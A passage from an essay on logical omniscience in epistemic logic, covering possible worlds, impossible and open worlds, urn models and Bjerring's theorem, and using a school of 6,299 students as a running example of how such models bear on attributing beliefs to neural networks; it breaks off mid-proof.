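# Impossible worlds and other models of belief for reasoners with limited computation, applied to neural networks

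## Why the standard logic of belief makes every believer logically omniscient

Epistemic logic is the part of philosophical logic that deals with knowledge and belief. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright began its modern form in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted it in terms of possible worlds, as most logicians, economists and computer scientists still do. Under that interpretation, anyone who believes some sentences also believes everything that follows from them, however long the proof. This is usually called logical omniscience, and hardly anyone accepts it as a description of real believers.

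People are not logically omniscient, and neither is any machine with limited time and memory. Since the 1970s, logicians have therefore built other models of belief, in which an agent need not have drawn all the consequences of its beliefs. These models have recently become useful in practice because researchers now attribute beliefs to neural networks, which have limited computation. Researchers do this when they look for signs of belief in a network's internal states or ask whether its statements are honest.

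### Possible worlds and the definition of belief

A possible world is a complete and logically consistent way things might be. For every sentence φ, exactly one of φ and its negation ¬φ is true there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the idea with a woman called Zoe, who wonders what is in a yard she cannot see into. She considers two sentences, "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard", which allow four possible worlds: both animals, only the hen, only the dog, or neither. Zoe hears a hen clucking but no barking. Her information rules out the two worlds without a hen and leaves the other two open.

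The accessible worlds are those that an agent's beliefs do not rule out. Zoe believes there is a hen because there is one at both of her accessible worlds. She has no belief either way about the dog because it is present at only one of them.

In formal terms a model has three parts: a set W of possible worlds, a relation R that holds between w and w′ when w′ is accessible from w, and a valuation V that fixes which simple sentences are true at which worlds. The rules for compound sentences are the familiar ones. ¬φ is true at a world when φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true there when both parts are. Belief, written B, gets the following clause:

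Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ such that wRw′.

The clause for knowledge has the same form, but logicians usually add that every world is accessible from itself, which guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true. An agent's beliefs can still be false, because the agent may have ruled out the actual world.

### How omniscience follows

If an agent at w believes both φ and φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ"), then by the clause for B, both are true at every world accessible from w. These are possible worlds, so the ordinary logic of "if" holds at each of them, and ψ is true there too. Since ψ is true at every accessible world, the agent also believes ψ. Belief is therefore closed under implication.

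The proof that the agent believes every logical truth is even shorter. A logical truth, however long or difficult, is true at all possible worlds and therefore at all accessible ones, so the agent believes it. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) record the two results as an axiom and a rule of the standard logic. Under the rule, whenever φ is provable, so is the statement that the agent knows φ.

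Together these give closure under logical consequence. If φ entails ψ, then φ → ψ is a logical truth, so the agent believes it, and an agent who also believes φ must believe ψ. The same holds for several premises, because if they are all true at every accessible world, so is anything they jointly entail.

The standard semantics also cannot distinguish between beliefs in sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, because it represents a sentence only by the set of worlds where it is true. If φ is true in all the accessible worlds, so is any such equivalent of φ, and an agent who believes one believes the other. Philosophers call a notion hyperintensional if it distinguishes between such sentences. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts a well-known example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could believe that England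 was able to avoid a war with France. That sentence is logically equivalent to a longer one, which adds "and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France". It would be odd to credit William with the longer belief, because he had no concept of nuclear war and more time for reasoning would not have given him one.

Choosing different accessible worlds would not avoid this. Conditions on R do affect which principles hold (letting every world access itself makes beliefs true, for example), but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem that closure under implication holds in every model of this type, whatever R is like. The semantics is also poorly suited to agents who make logical mistakes. If someone believes both φ and ¬φ, no possible world fits those beliefs, so no world is accessible. Any statement about "every accessible world" is then trivially true, so the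 agent believes every sentence. Halpern and Pucella allow for this case. The usual alternative is to require at least one accessible world, but then nobody can have contradictory beliefs.

### The school with 6,299 students

Suppose an agent reads in a school's annual report that the school has 6,299 students, and believes it. The agent knows what a prime number is but has never considered whether 6,299 is prime, and answers "I don't know" when asked. In fact, 6,299 is prime. One can prove this by dividing it by each of the 22 primes from 2 to 79 and finding a remainder every time. Larger primes don't need checking, because the square of the next prime, 83, exceeds 6,299.

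The school has 6,299 students at every accessible world, and 6,299 is prime at every possible world. The number of students is therefore prime at every accessible world, so by the clause for B the agent already believes that it is prime. The same semantics implies that everyone always believed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes that had no proof until November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified one as correct.

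The example assumes, as philosophers normally do, that mathematical truths hold at every possible world. Propositional logic alone would treat "6,299 is prime" as a simple sentence and allow worlds where it is false. Even without the assumption, the primality of 6,299 follows by logic alone from a few elementary axioms of arithmetic and the definition of "prime". An agent who believes those premises therefore still counts as believing that 6,299 is prime.

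The result is even worse for an agent who makes an arithmetic mistake. Someone who hastily takes 6,299 to be a multiple of 7 (it is one less than 6,300, which is a multiple) believes something that is true at no possible world, so on the standard semantics this person believes everything.

Defenders of possible worlds have questioned whether such cases really show a failure of omniscience. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the evidence against omniscience consists of things people say and do, such as saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" or making a stupid move at chess. What people say about their own knowledge can mislead. A man in a T-shirt may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, when he is quite sure it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. He doesn't know a fact about the Fahrenheit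 scale, and some apparent ignorance of mathematics may likewise be ignorance about words.

This explanation does not carry over easily to the school. The agent understands "prime" and the numeral "6,299", and the facts about meaning and arithmetic that the agent knows entail that the sentence "6,299 is prime" expresses a truth. By closure, the agent therefore believes that it does. Schwarz concedes that the appeal to words does not resolve some hard cases. A poor chess player who walks into a checkmate in two moves knew where each piece could go, and a friend who explained the mate afterwards would not be telling the player any new fact about the board. Schwarz calls this a problem "of access, not ignorance", because the player had all the information but had not put it together.

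### Several conditions under one name

"Logical omniscience" refers to several related conditions, and a theory can reject some and keep others. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) lists seven for knowledge. The table restates them for belief and applies each to an agent who believes that the school has 6,299 students.

| Condition | Definition | In the school example |
|---|---|---|
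| Belief in all valid sentences | If φ is valid, then Bφ | The agent believes that 6,299 is prime |
| Closure under logical entailment | If φ entails ψ and Bφ, then Bψ | The agent believes that the number of students is prime |
| Closure under logical equivalence | If φ and ψ are equivalent and Bφ, then Bψ | The agent believes that the school has 6,299 students and 6,299 is prime |
| Closure under valid implication | If φ → ψ is valid and Bφ, then Bψ | As for entailment |
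| Closure under believed implication | If Bφ and B(φ → ψ), then Bψ | Nothing follows about primes until the agent believes "if there are 6,299 students, their number is prime" |
| Closure under conjunction | If B(φ ∧ ψ), then Bφ and Bψ | An agent who believes "6,299 students and 400 teachers" believes each half |
| Closure under disjunction | If Bφ, then B(φ or ψ) for any ψ | The agent believes "the school has 6,299 students or neutrinos have mass", with or without the concept of a neutrino |

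The conditions differ in how much they require of a reasoner. It is hard to imagine someone who believes that there are 6,299 students and 400 teachers but does not believe that there are 400 teachers. Closure under disjunction is an equally simple step, but it can imply that William III had beliefs about nuclear war. No finite reasoner can believe all valid sentences. The agent in the school example does not directly violate closure under believed implication, because the agent never formed the relevant "if" belief.

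Jago calls closure under entailment the strongest condition, one that implies all the others. This is right if several premises can jointly entail a conclusion, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of omniscience. If the condition applies to only one believed sentence at a time, it is weaker, because an agent could believe φ and believe φ → ψ without believing ψ. The missing condition is that an agent who believes φ and believes ψ also believes φ ∧ ψ. It is not on Jago's list, where closure under conjunction means that an agent who believes φ ∧ ψ also believes each conjunct. The standard semantics still imposes the missing condition, because two sentences that are each true at every accessible world are also true together at every accessible world.

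### Hintikka's defence of 1962

Hintikka saw the difficulty from the start. In *Knowledge and Belief* he wrote that one may not infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since the person may not see the connection. He kept his rules but reinterpreted them as sorting sets of statements into those a person can defend and those a person cannot, without describing what goes on in anyone's mind.

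Suppose the agent in the school example says, "There are 6,299 students, but I don't know whether their number is prime." This is an honest report, and Hintikka would not call it inconsistent, a word that in ordinary use suggests irrationality or bad faith. But if someone took the agent through the 22 divisions, the agent would accept each step and after the last one could not reasonably go on saying "I don't know". Hintikka calls such a statement indefensible. When his logic licenses the step from "the agent knows that p" to "the agent knows that q", it typically means that denying the conclusion would be indefensible in this sense.

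The philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected to the word "indefensible". If an agent has overlooked a consequence, then it is true that the agent does not know that consequence. It is strange to call a true statement indefensible when any fault lies in the agent's reasoning.

Jago makes a more damaging objection, which goes back to Chisholm and Hocutt. On Hintikka's explanation, not knowing q is indefensible when an argument the agent would accept leads from what the agent knows to q. This test does not match the rules of his logic. Almost everyone accepts that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, so by this test it is indefensible not to know it. But the logic does not require anyone to know it, because it is not a truth of logic. The logic also requires agents to know some consequences for which they would accept no argument. A consequence may be too long for any physical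 being to read, or it may depend on a classical rule of inference that the agent rejects on principle, as intuitionist logicians do.

One can repair the test by no longer requiring the agent's acceptance and asking only whether q can be proved from p. The test then matches the rules perfectly but no longer explains them. Saying that someone who knows p counts as knowing q because q is provable from p only restates the rules. Hocutt concluded that epistemic logic, understood this way, is "merely logic applied to the propositional contents" of claims to knowledge.

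So the defence shifts from what an agent believes to what its beliefs commit it to. These commitments are also worth studying, and much later work calls them implicit beliefs. An agent's implicit beliefs are everything that follows from its explicit beliefs, which are the ones it actually holds. Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) proposed a separate logic for explicit belief, so that agents are omniscient only in their implicit beliefs. The agent in the school example believes implicitly but not explicitly that the number of students is prime. Omniscience about implicit belief does little harm, because nobody expects an agent to answer questions using beliefs it holds only implicitly.

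Assuming logical omniscience does cause problems when the difficulty of computation matters. Halpern and Pucella mention computer security, where one wants to reason about an attacker who cannot factor a large number. On the standard semantics, an attacker who knows the number already knows its factors, so the semantics cannot represent a secret that depends on factoring being hard.

Hintikka (1989), in a volume that reprints a paper of his from the 1970s, calls the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken". Jago sets out the paper's argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

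- An agent knows φ exactly when φ is true at every accessible world.
- Some agents know a sentence and fail to know one of its logical consequences.
- A sentence is logically true exactly when it is true at every possible world.
- Every accessible world is logically possible.

Hintikka gave up the last claim and gave agents access to impossible worlds, where the laws of logic may fail. Other logicians have instead changed the definition of knowledge or belief so that it also depends on what the agent can consider or compute.

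### Belief in neural networks

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through successive layers of simple units, whose settings it learns from data. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A language model is a neural network that continues text. In a forward pass, it runs the input through its layers once and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes longer passages by adding each new token to the input and running again. Many models generate written reasoning before they answer. Researchers also examine the activations directly, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to identify some property of the input from them, such as whether a sentence is true.

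Suppose that someone tells a language model that a school has 6,299 students and asks whether the number is prime. The model could well answer wrongly if it has to answer at once, using only the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, but correctly if it can first write out a test of each divisor. A probe might also classify "the school has 6,299 students" as true while giving no clear verdict on "the number of students is prime". To say what the model believes, we have to decide how much weight to give each of these observations. The standard semantics doesn't help us decide, because 6,299 is prime, and so it implies that a model that believes the figure also believes that the number is prime in all of these cases.

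The decision affects judgments of honesty. To lie is, roughly, to assert what one believes to be false, so calling a statement a lie presupposes a view of what the speaker believes. If the model accepts the figure of 6,299 and then replies that the number of students is not prime, the standard semantics implies that it has contradicted its own belief, even if it only miscalculated.

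## Impossible worlds: how the semantics works

In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975), Hintikka kept the clause for belief but let some of the accessible worlds be logically impossible. He argued that people follow the consequences of what they know only so far, so they may have to consider options that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. For example, a world where the school has 6,299 students and 6,299 is not prime looks possible to an agent who has not done the 22 divisions that show 6,299 is prime.

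Hintikka did not want to admit every contradiction. His article describes "worlds so subtly inconsistent that the inconsistency could not be known" by an everyday logician, and he builds them from Veikko Rantala's urn models.

### Urn models

Hintikka treated a sentence with quantifiers, such as "everyone" and "someone", as a game in which two players draw individuals from an urn. One player tries to show that the sentence is true and draws for "someone", while the opponent draws for "everyone". The sentence is true if the first player can win whatever the opponent does. The sentence's depth is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another, which is also the largest number of draws possible in the game.

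In an urn model, the individuals in the urn may change between draws, whereas in ordinary logic they stay the same. *A Sequent Calculus for Urn Logic* (French, 2015) defines such a model as a triple ⟨U, D, V⟩. U is the initial stock of individuals, D fixes what is in the urn after any given sequence of draws, and V interprets the predicates. Suppose that U contains a and b, that only a has the property F, and that b stays out of the urn once drawn. After b is drawn, everything left in the urn has F, but b does not. So the sentence "for every y, if everything has F, then y has F" is false in this model, although it is a truth of ordinary logic.

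Such a change can remain hidden for several draws, as an example adapted from Jago illustrates. Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself. Both are in the urn for the first two draws, and then Ann disappears. "Someone knows everyone" needs two draws and is true because of Ann, just as it would be if the urn never changed. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" needs three. With an unchanging urn it is false, because the only person Bob knows is Bob, who doesn't know Ann. In the changing urn it is true, because by the third draw "everyone" covers only Bob. (Jago's figure leaves the other person in the urn, but then the sentence is false in both models.)

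Someone who considers only sentences of depth two cannot detect anything wrong with this urn. Hintikka therefore measured an agent's logical competence by a number d and let the agent access urn models that stay constant for the first d draws. These models agree with ordinary models on every sentence of depth d or less, so the agent can miss only logical truths of greater depth.

The proposal removes only part of logical omniscience. Sentences without quantifiers require no draws, and Rantala proved that every truth of propositional logic holds in every urn model. Hintikka's agents therefore believe all of those truths and every propositional consequence of their beliefs.

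Depth is also a poor measure of difficulty. Jago imagines a mathematician who proves a theorem of depth n, so she must be competent to at least that depth. In the model, she then knows every consequence of her knowledge that has depth n − 1, including ones unrelated to the theorem. The school example has the same problem. Calling a number prime means that no two numbers greater than 1 multiply to give it, and stating this takes two quantifiers whether the number is 7 or 6,299. "If the axioms of arithmetic hold, then 6,299 is prime" is therefore no deeper than the same sentence about 7, and an agent competent to that depth believes both.

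### The general definition

In 1982 Rantala published a more general semantics, in which any logical law can fail at an impossible world, whether or not it involves quantifiers. Wansing (1990), in *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief*, states it for several agents at once. For a single agent, a model has four parts:

- a non-empty set P of possible worlds;
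- a set I of impossible worlds, which may be empty;
- an accessibility relation R, which can link worlds of either kind;
- a valuation V, which gives each sentence the value 1 (true) or 0 (not true) at each world.

At every possible world w, ¬ and ∧ keep their clauses from the standard semantics, so the value of a compound sentence depends on the values of its parts. The clause for B now covers worlds of both kinds:

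V(Bφ, w) = 1 if and only if V(φ, w′) = 1 for every w′ in P or I such that wRw′.

At an impossible world, V assigns a value to each sentence directly, without such clauses, as if the sentence had no parts. φ and ¬φ may both be true there, or neither may be, and φ ∧ ψ may be true even if φ is not.

A sentence is valid if it is true at every possible world of every model. This definition does not require truth at impossible worlds, so all the laws of ordinary propositional logic remain valid. Impossible worlds affect the truth of a sentence at a possible world only through the clause for B.

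Using impossible worlds does not commit anyone to real contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains that this problem arises only if an impossible world is a place where impossible things literally happen. Most theorists take it to be a representation, such as a set of sentences. A set can contain both φ and ¬φ without both being true.

### The school again

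A model with two worlds is enough for the school example. The following letters abbreviate sentences:

- s: the school has 6,299 students
- t: the school has 400 teachers
- m: 6,299 is prime
- q: the number of students is prime
- n: neutrinos have mass

Let w be a possible world where all five are true, and v an impossible world where only s, s → q, s ∧ t and ¬m are true. The agent is at w and can access both worlds, so it believes whatever is true at both.

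| Sentence | At w | At v | Does the agent believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | true | true | yes |
| m | true | not true | no |
| ¬m | not true | true | no |
| q | true | not true | no |
| s → q | true | true | yes |
| s ∧ m | true | not true | no |
| s ∧ t | true | true | yes |
| t | true | not true | no |
| s ∨ n ("s or n") | true | not true | no |

The agent believes there are 6,299 students and has no belief either way about whether 6,299 is prime, which fits the answer "I don't know".

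All seven conditions on Jago's list fail here. The agent does not believe m, which holds at every possible world if mathematical truths do. It also doesn't believe the purely logical truth s ∨ ¬s, because s ∨ ¬s is not true at v. It believes s but not q, which s entails, so closure under entailment and closure under valid implication both fail. Closure under equivalence fails because s and s ∧ m are true at the same possible worlds, but the agent believes s and not s ∧ m. Closure under believed implication fails because it believes s and s → q but not q. Closure under conjunction fails because it believes s ∧ t but not t, and closure under disjunction fails because it believes s but not s ∨ n. The condition missing from Jago's list also fails, because the agent believes s and s → q but not their conjunction.

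We wanted a model in which the agent can overlook m, but we had no reason to want an agent who believes "6,299 students and 400 teachers" without believing "400 teachers". The definition allows any list, and we got this agent only because we put s ∧ t on the list for v and left t off.

The model can also represent mistakes. Suppose the agent takes 6,299 to be a multiple of 7, and so can no longer access w. The agent then believes only the four sentences true at v, including the false ¬m. On the standard semantics, the same mistake led the agent to believe every sentence.

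### Why no principle of belief survives

The school model generalises to any set X of sentences. We can define an impossible world where the sentences in X are true and no others are. An agent at a possible world who can access only that impossible world believes exactly the sentences in X. Every set of sentences is therefore the belief set of some agent in some model.

It follows that no rule of inference holds for belief. If a rule goes from beliefs in φ₁, …, φₙ to a belief in some other sentence ψ, a model where X contains φ₁, …, φₙ but not ψ is a counterexample. An agent can also believe both φ and ¬φ, because X may contain both. The only valid sentences about belief are instances of propositional tautologies, such as "the agent believes s or does not believe s". Wansing records the same result, that the class of all such models yields only classical propositional logic.

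Wansing regards this as an advantage. Ordinary logic does not settle how "taller than" behaves, and anyone who needs a principle about it adds one as an axiom. Wansing, following Rantala, suggests treating "believes" the same way, since a real person's beliefs may follow no pattern. Restricting the worlds can then recover particular principles. For example, beliefs are closed under believed implication if ψ is true at every impossible world where φ and φ → ψ are true. That restriction would exclude v from the school model.

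### Worlds that obey a weaker logic

Many logicians have wanted impossible worlds with more structure than this. In the early 1970s, Max Cresswell proposed that words such as "not" and "and" have non-standard meanings at some worlds, so "φ and not φ" could be true there without anything impossible happening. Cresswell conceded that this doesn't explain how a contradiction could be true, just as calling birds "pigs" doesn't show how pigs could fly.

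Jago replies that such worlds cannot explain ignorance of logic. First-year students quickly learn to tell the standard "and" from a deviant one, so they could rule out every world where the word is used deviantly. They would then know every tautology, but they do not. So to represent their ignorance, we need worlds where contradictions are true in the ordinary sense of the words.

Levesque replaced worlds with situations. A situation may support the truth of a simple sentence, its falsity, both or neither. It supports the truth of ¬φ when it supports the falsity of φ, and the truth of φ ∧ ψ when it supports the truth of both φ and ψ. An agent has a set of situations and explicitly believes a sentence when all of them support its truth. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true at every possible world that agrees with at least one of these situations on everything that situation settles.

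This works well for William III, whose situations support neither the truth nor the falsity of "England can avoid a nuclear war". They therefore do not support "England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war", so he doesn't explicitly believe it. Someone with contradictory explicit beliefs also no longer has to believe every other sentence. Closure under believed implication fails too, if φ → ψ means "not φ, or ψ". A situation that supports both the truth and the falsity of s supports s → q because it supports the falsity of s, but it need not support q.

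However, situations are still closed under first-degree entailment, which is weaker than classical logic. Sedlár and Vigiani note that explicit belief in Levesque's model is therefore closed under it too. The proof is the same as the one for omniscience, with first-degree entailment in place of classical logic. If every accessible point is closed under a rule, so are the agent's beliefs. William III therefore still believes that England can avoid a war with France or can avoid a nuclear war. An agent who believes s also believes s with any even number of negation signs in front of it. Jago considers a sentence with more negation signs than there are electrons in the universe, which nobody could ever write down.

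Jago also derives a stranger consequence. Suppose an agent believes both φ and φ → ψ. Each of its situations then supports φ, and also supports either ψ or ¬φ. Any situation that supports ¬φ therefore supports φ ∧ ¬φ, so the agent must believe ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ¬φ). In the school example, it believes "the number of students is prime, or else there both are and are not 6,299 students". Almost anyone who believed this would reject the contradiction and conclude that the number is prime, but the model allows the agent to believe the disjunction without drawing that conclusion.

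We think this shows the problem with using a weaker logic to model limited reasoning. A weaker logic divides inferences by the rules they use, while real reasoners are limited mainly by the amount of work. In Levesque's model, an agent can fail to make the single inference "if s then q; s; so q", which nearly everybody manages, but never fails to complete a chain of a million permitted steps. Levesque hoped that the logic would be "more viable computationally", but Wansing points out that a weaker logic is not always easier to compute with. The model may suit other purposes better. Sedlár and Vigiani describe it as a simple picture of agents who put relevance ahead of logical consequence.

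Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom (1980) weakened the logic differently, by superposing two possible worlds to form an impossible one. Whatever is true at either possible world is true at the superposed world. If a man is 1.70 metres tall at one and 1.90 at the other, both heights are true at the superposed world, but a single sentence asserting both need not be true there. This blocks inferences that need several premises but keeps all those that need only one. It does not help with the school example, because any possible world where the school has 6,299 students is also one where the number of students is prime, and both sentences carry over to the superposed world.

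### Open worlds

The philosopher Graham Priest calls worlds like v open, because they are not closed under any rule of inference except the trivial one from φ to φ. Formally, they are Rantala's impossible worlds. Priest adds principles about which open worlds exist, including that for any two different sentences φ and ψ, there is a world where φ is true and ψ is not. This guarantees worlds where a conjunction is true but its first half is not, which the weaker logics above do not allow.

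The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even this principle is not quite enough to break every rule, because it concerns one premise at a time. To model an agent who believes φ and ψ separately but not their conjunction, we need a world where φ and ψ are both true and their conjunction is not. We would have to add that such worlds exist, which amounts to stating outright that any combination of sentences can be true at a world while any others are not.

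The Encyclopedia's argument from belief gives a better reason for open worlds. For any set of premises and any further conclusion, it seems that somebody could believe the premises without believing the conclusion. To represent that person's beliefs by a set of worlds, we need at least one world where the premises are true and the conclusion isn't. The argument seems right for very long sentences and for people who are confused or inattentive. It is less clear for "6,299 students and 400 teachers", because we might doubt that someone who claimed to believe this but denied the second half had understood it.

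### Is content now as fine as syntax?

Philosophers also use worlds to explain what sentences mean, by taking a sentence's content to be the set of worlds where it is true. With possible worlds alone, all mathematical truths have the same content, which makes content too coarse. With open worlds, Priest's principle ensures that no two sentences have the same content. For example, "the school has 6,299 students and 400 teachers" differs in content from "the school has 400 teachers and 6,299 students".

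Robert Stalnaker, a leading defender of possible worlds, argued in 1996 that impossible worlds are harmless but explain little. For example, if a world is a set of propositions, we can't explain propositions as sets of worlds without circularity. The Encyclopedia replies that the same circularity threatens many theories of possible worlds, and that we can build worlds from something else, such as sentences.

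Building impossible worlds from sentences avoids the circle but makes the fineness of content harder to accept. Bjerring and Schwarz argue in *Granularity problems* that adopting impossible worlds would mean giving up most of the features that made the possible-worlds framework attractive. They add that the considerations against very coarse contents also count against very fine ones. Timothy Williamson likens the approach to overfitting in statistics, where a model fits the noise in the data along with the pattern. He thinks speakers' judgments about such sentences contain errors, so a theory of meaning that accommodates all the judgments accommodates the errors too. Even Jago, a long-standing advocate of impossible worlds, has come to think that a "medium-grained approach" is worth taking seriously, as he writes in *A Granular Synthesis*.

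One remedy is to require every world to treat certain pairs of sentences alike, such as φ ∧ ψ and ψ ∧ φ, so that whoever believes one also believes the other. Each such requirement brings back a small part of logical omniscience. This is harmless for two short conjuncts, but less so if the requirement lets us rearrange a conjunction of ten thousand.

The Encyclopedia considers a related objection perhaps the most serious. We understand new sentences by working out their meanings from the meanings of their parts. If the truth of ¬φ at a world does not depend on the truth of φ there, it is hard to see how the content of ¬φ could depend on the content of φ. Francesco Berto and Jago answered this objection in a 2019 book. They take worlds to be sets of sentences in a special language, and argue that a sentence's grammatical structure can be recovered from the set of worlds where it is true. Contents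 then combine as the sentences do. It is still an open question whether this account is acceptable, and it seems to us to meet the objection about meaning by accepting much of the one about fineness.

### Is the model only a list of beliefs?

The objection that matters most for attributing beliefs is that open worlds may be unnecessary. Kurt Konolige and others had modelled an agent's beliefs simply as a set of sentences, without worlds. Jago (2006) shows that the two approaches give the same results about what an agent believes. For any set of worlds an agent can access, there is an open world where the only true sentences are those true at all of them. We can therefore replace the accessible worlds with that one world, then drop it and keep only the set of sentences true there.

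In the school model, the sentences true at both w and v are s, s → q and s ∧ t. An agent who can access a single world where only these three are true has the same beliefs. This single-world model no longer represents belief as ruling out possibilities, and there is apparently no longer a reason to use worlds.

Defenders can answer that conditions on accessibility explain principles about knowledge, such as that whatever an agent knows is true. Jago is not persuaded, because requiring every sentence in the set to be true gives the same principle without worlds.

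Jago has a better answer, which concerns what an agent regards as possible. A sentence φ is possible for an agent when it is true at some accessible world. In the school model, "6,299 is prime" and "6,299 is not prime" are both possible for the agent, because one is true at w and the other at v. Neither is possible in the single-world model, although the agent's beliefs are the same. So the two-world model contains information that the list of beliefs leaves out. A critic could add a second list, of the sentences the agent regards as possible, but would then have to explain how the two lists are related.

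Daniel Nolan's work suggests a different defence, that impossible worlds are useful outside the theory of belief. Nolan proposes that, for everything impossible, there is an impossible world where it is true. Such worlds help to explain conditionals like "if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed". The standard theory counts this as true only because Hobbes squares the circle in no possible world, so it also counts "if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would not have been amazed" as true. Nolan instead considers the impossible worlds most similar to ours where Hobbes does square the circle. A list of someone's beliefs couldn't be used to explain conditionals in this way, but that doesn't show that impossible worlds are better than the list as an account of belief.

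The unrestricted semantics is too flexible to show that a neural network has beliefs. Whatever sentences researchers decide a language model believes, some impossible-worlds model fits them, so a good fit is no evidence that the language model believes anything. To provide evidence, the semantics would have to restrict the accessible worlds so that some patterns of behaviour would be inconsistent with it.

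Berto and Jago both favour a restriction based on what an agent can work out. In Jago's version, a relation links each open world to worlds that add one truth, derived from the existing ones in a single step of reasoning. A chain of these worlds represents a course of reasoning. If an explicit contradiction is true at the 256th world in a chain and an agent has the resources to reason that far, the first world is not accessible to that agent, but it may be accessible to one with less time or memory.

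## Why competent but limited reasoners are hard to model with worlds

Restricting accessibility by what an agent can work out requires distinguishing contradictions the agent can find from those it can't. David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of possible worlds, discussed this distinction in a letter to Graham Priest, which the philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring quotes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*. Lewis writes that he does reason about "subtly impossible" situations, but rejects suppositions that lead to blatant impossibilities. He saw many uses for impossible worlds, but all of them seemed to require telling the subtle cases from the blatant ones, and "that's just what I don't understand".

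Lewis was describing a competent but limited reasoner, one that draws obvious consequences and misses some remote ones. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper test competence by asking an agent whether something that follows trivially from its beliefs is true. A competent agent can immediately answer "yes". Explanations of ordinary behaviour rely on this ability. Suppose someone sees heavy snow outside and believes that one should wear a winter jacket in heavy snow. These two beliefs explain why the person puts on a jacket only if the person can combine them.

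A program that searches for proofs in classical logic is also competent but limited. It may use every classical rule, so a weaker logic would not describe its limits. It misses whatever it has not had the time or memory to derive.

### The collapse argument

Suppose an agent believes A, A → B, B → C and C → D, and also believes whatever follows from its beliefs by one application of modus ponens, the rule that derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Then it believes B. From B and B → C it comes to believe C, and from C and C → D it comes to believe D.

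Every proof, however long, consists of single steps, so an agent whose beliefs are closed under each rule of a complete logical system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. This collapse argument also works if "trivial" means up to ten steps instead of one. It does not depend on worlds, so choosing different worlds cannot avoid it.

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, infers that every agent short of omniscience fails to know something that follows trivially from what it knows. Jago calls this an epistemic oversight. (Both Jago and Bjerring write mainly about knowledge, but say that their main points carry over to belief.)

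Oversights may seem easy to explain, since someone writing out a proof may get distracted before the next line and so never form a belief about it. Jago replies that people believe many things they have never considered. For example, anyone who makes plans for next week believes that aliens will not abduct them before then. A good test for such beliefs is whether the person would agree if asked, and trivial consequences seem to pass it. However, Bjerring and Skipper point out that a question can itself prompt the inference that answers it, so a "yes" does not show whether the person already believed the answer or just worked it out.

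A definition of competence can easily reintroduce closure by accident. Bjerring defines a "moderately ideal" agent as one who never fails to know what she can infer in one step from what she knows, and adds that if she knows (A ∧ B) ∧ C, she may fail to know A. The definition does not allow this, because one step gives her knowledge of A ∧ B, and another step from there gives A. Bjerring then suggests a reading that avoids the problem, in which she knows a stock of sentences and whatever follows from it in one step, but the rules do not apply again to these additions. She can then know A ∧ B without knowing A, which is the kind of oversight that must exist according to the collapse argument.

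### Blatant and subtle inconsistency

By the same argument, a world that contains every trivial consequence of its truths contains all their logical consequences. A weaker proposal lets impossible worlds omit trivial consequences and excludes only worlds that contain a blatant contradiction. Bjerring proved that this also fails if every world is complete, meaning that it contains φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ.

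The paper grew out of Bjerring's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, which uses bets to illustrate the difference between blatant and subtle impossibilities. Bjerring would refuse to stake a laptop on Fermat's Last Theorem to win a penny, but would accept any such bet that a certain bicycle is not red and blue all over.

For the theorem, a set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if a contradiction (some φ together with ¬φ) follows from it by at most one application of a rule of inference. It is subtly inconsistent if deriving a contradiction takes more steps. A world is blatantly impossible if it contains a blatant inconsistency.

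This definition counts inference steps and ignores the length of the sentence. A sentence of the form φ ∧ ¬φ is blatantly inconsistent even if φ is a million words long, because Bjerring allows an agent to infer both halves of a conjunction in one step. That is odd for a reasoner with limited memory. But length would be a poor measure too. "Every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes" is short, but neither it nor its negation is obviously false.

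For an example, let A be "it is Monday", B "it is term time" and C "the school is open". The set {A, A → C, ¬C} is blatantly inconsistent, because one use of modus ponens gives C. This set is subtly inconsistent:

{A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C}

Deriving a contradiction takes at least two steps. From A and A → (B → C) we get B → C, and from that and B we get C, which contradicts ¬C.

Now suppose we try to extend the set to a complete world. The world must contain either B → C or its negation.

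- If it contains B → C, then B → C and B give C in one step, and the world already contains ¬C.
- If it contains ¬(B → C), then A and A → (B → C) give B → C in one step, which contradicts ¬(B → C).

Either way, the inconsistency has become blatant. The original four sentences included neither the intermediate result B → C nor its negation, but a complete world must include one of them.

### Bjerring's theorem

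The same happens with every inconsistency. Bjerring's proof considers only ¬ and →, since the other connectives of propositional logic can be defined from them. Let w be any complete world.

If w contains both φ and ¬φ for some sentence φ, it is blatantly impossible, and no inference is needed to see this. So suppose that w contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ for every sentence φ.

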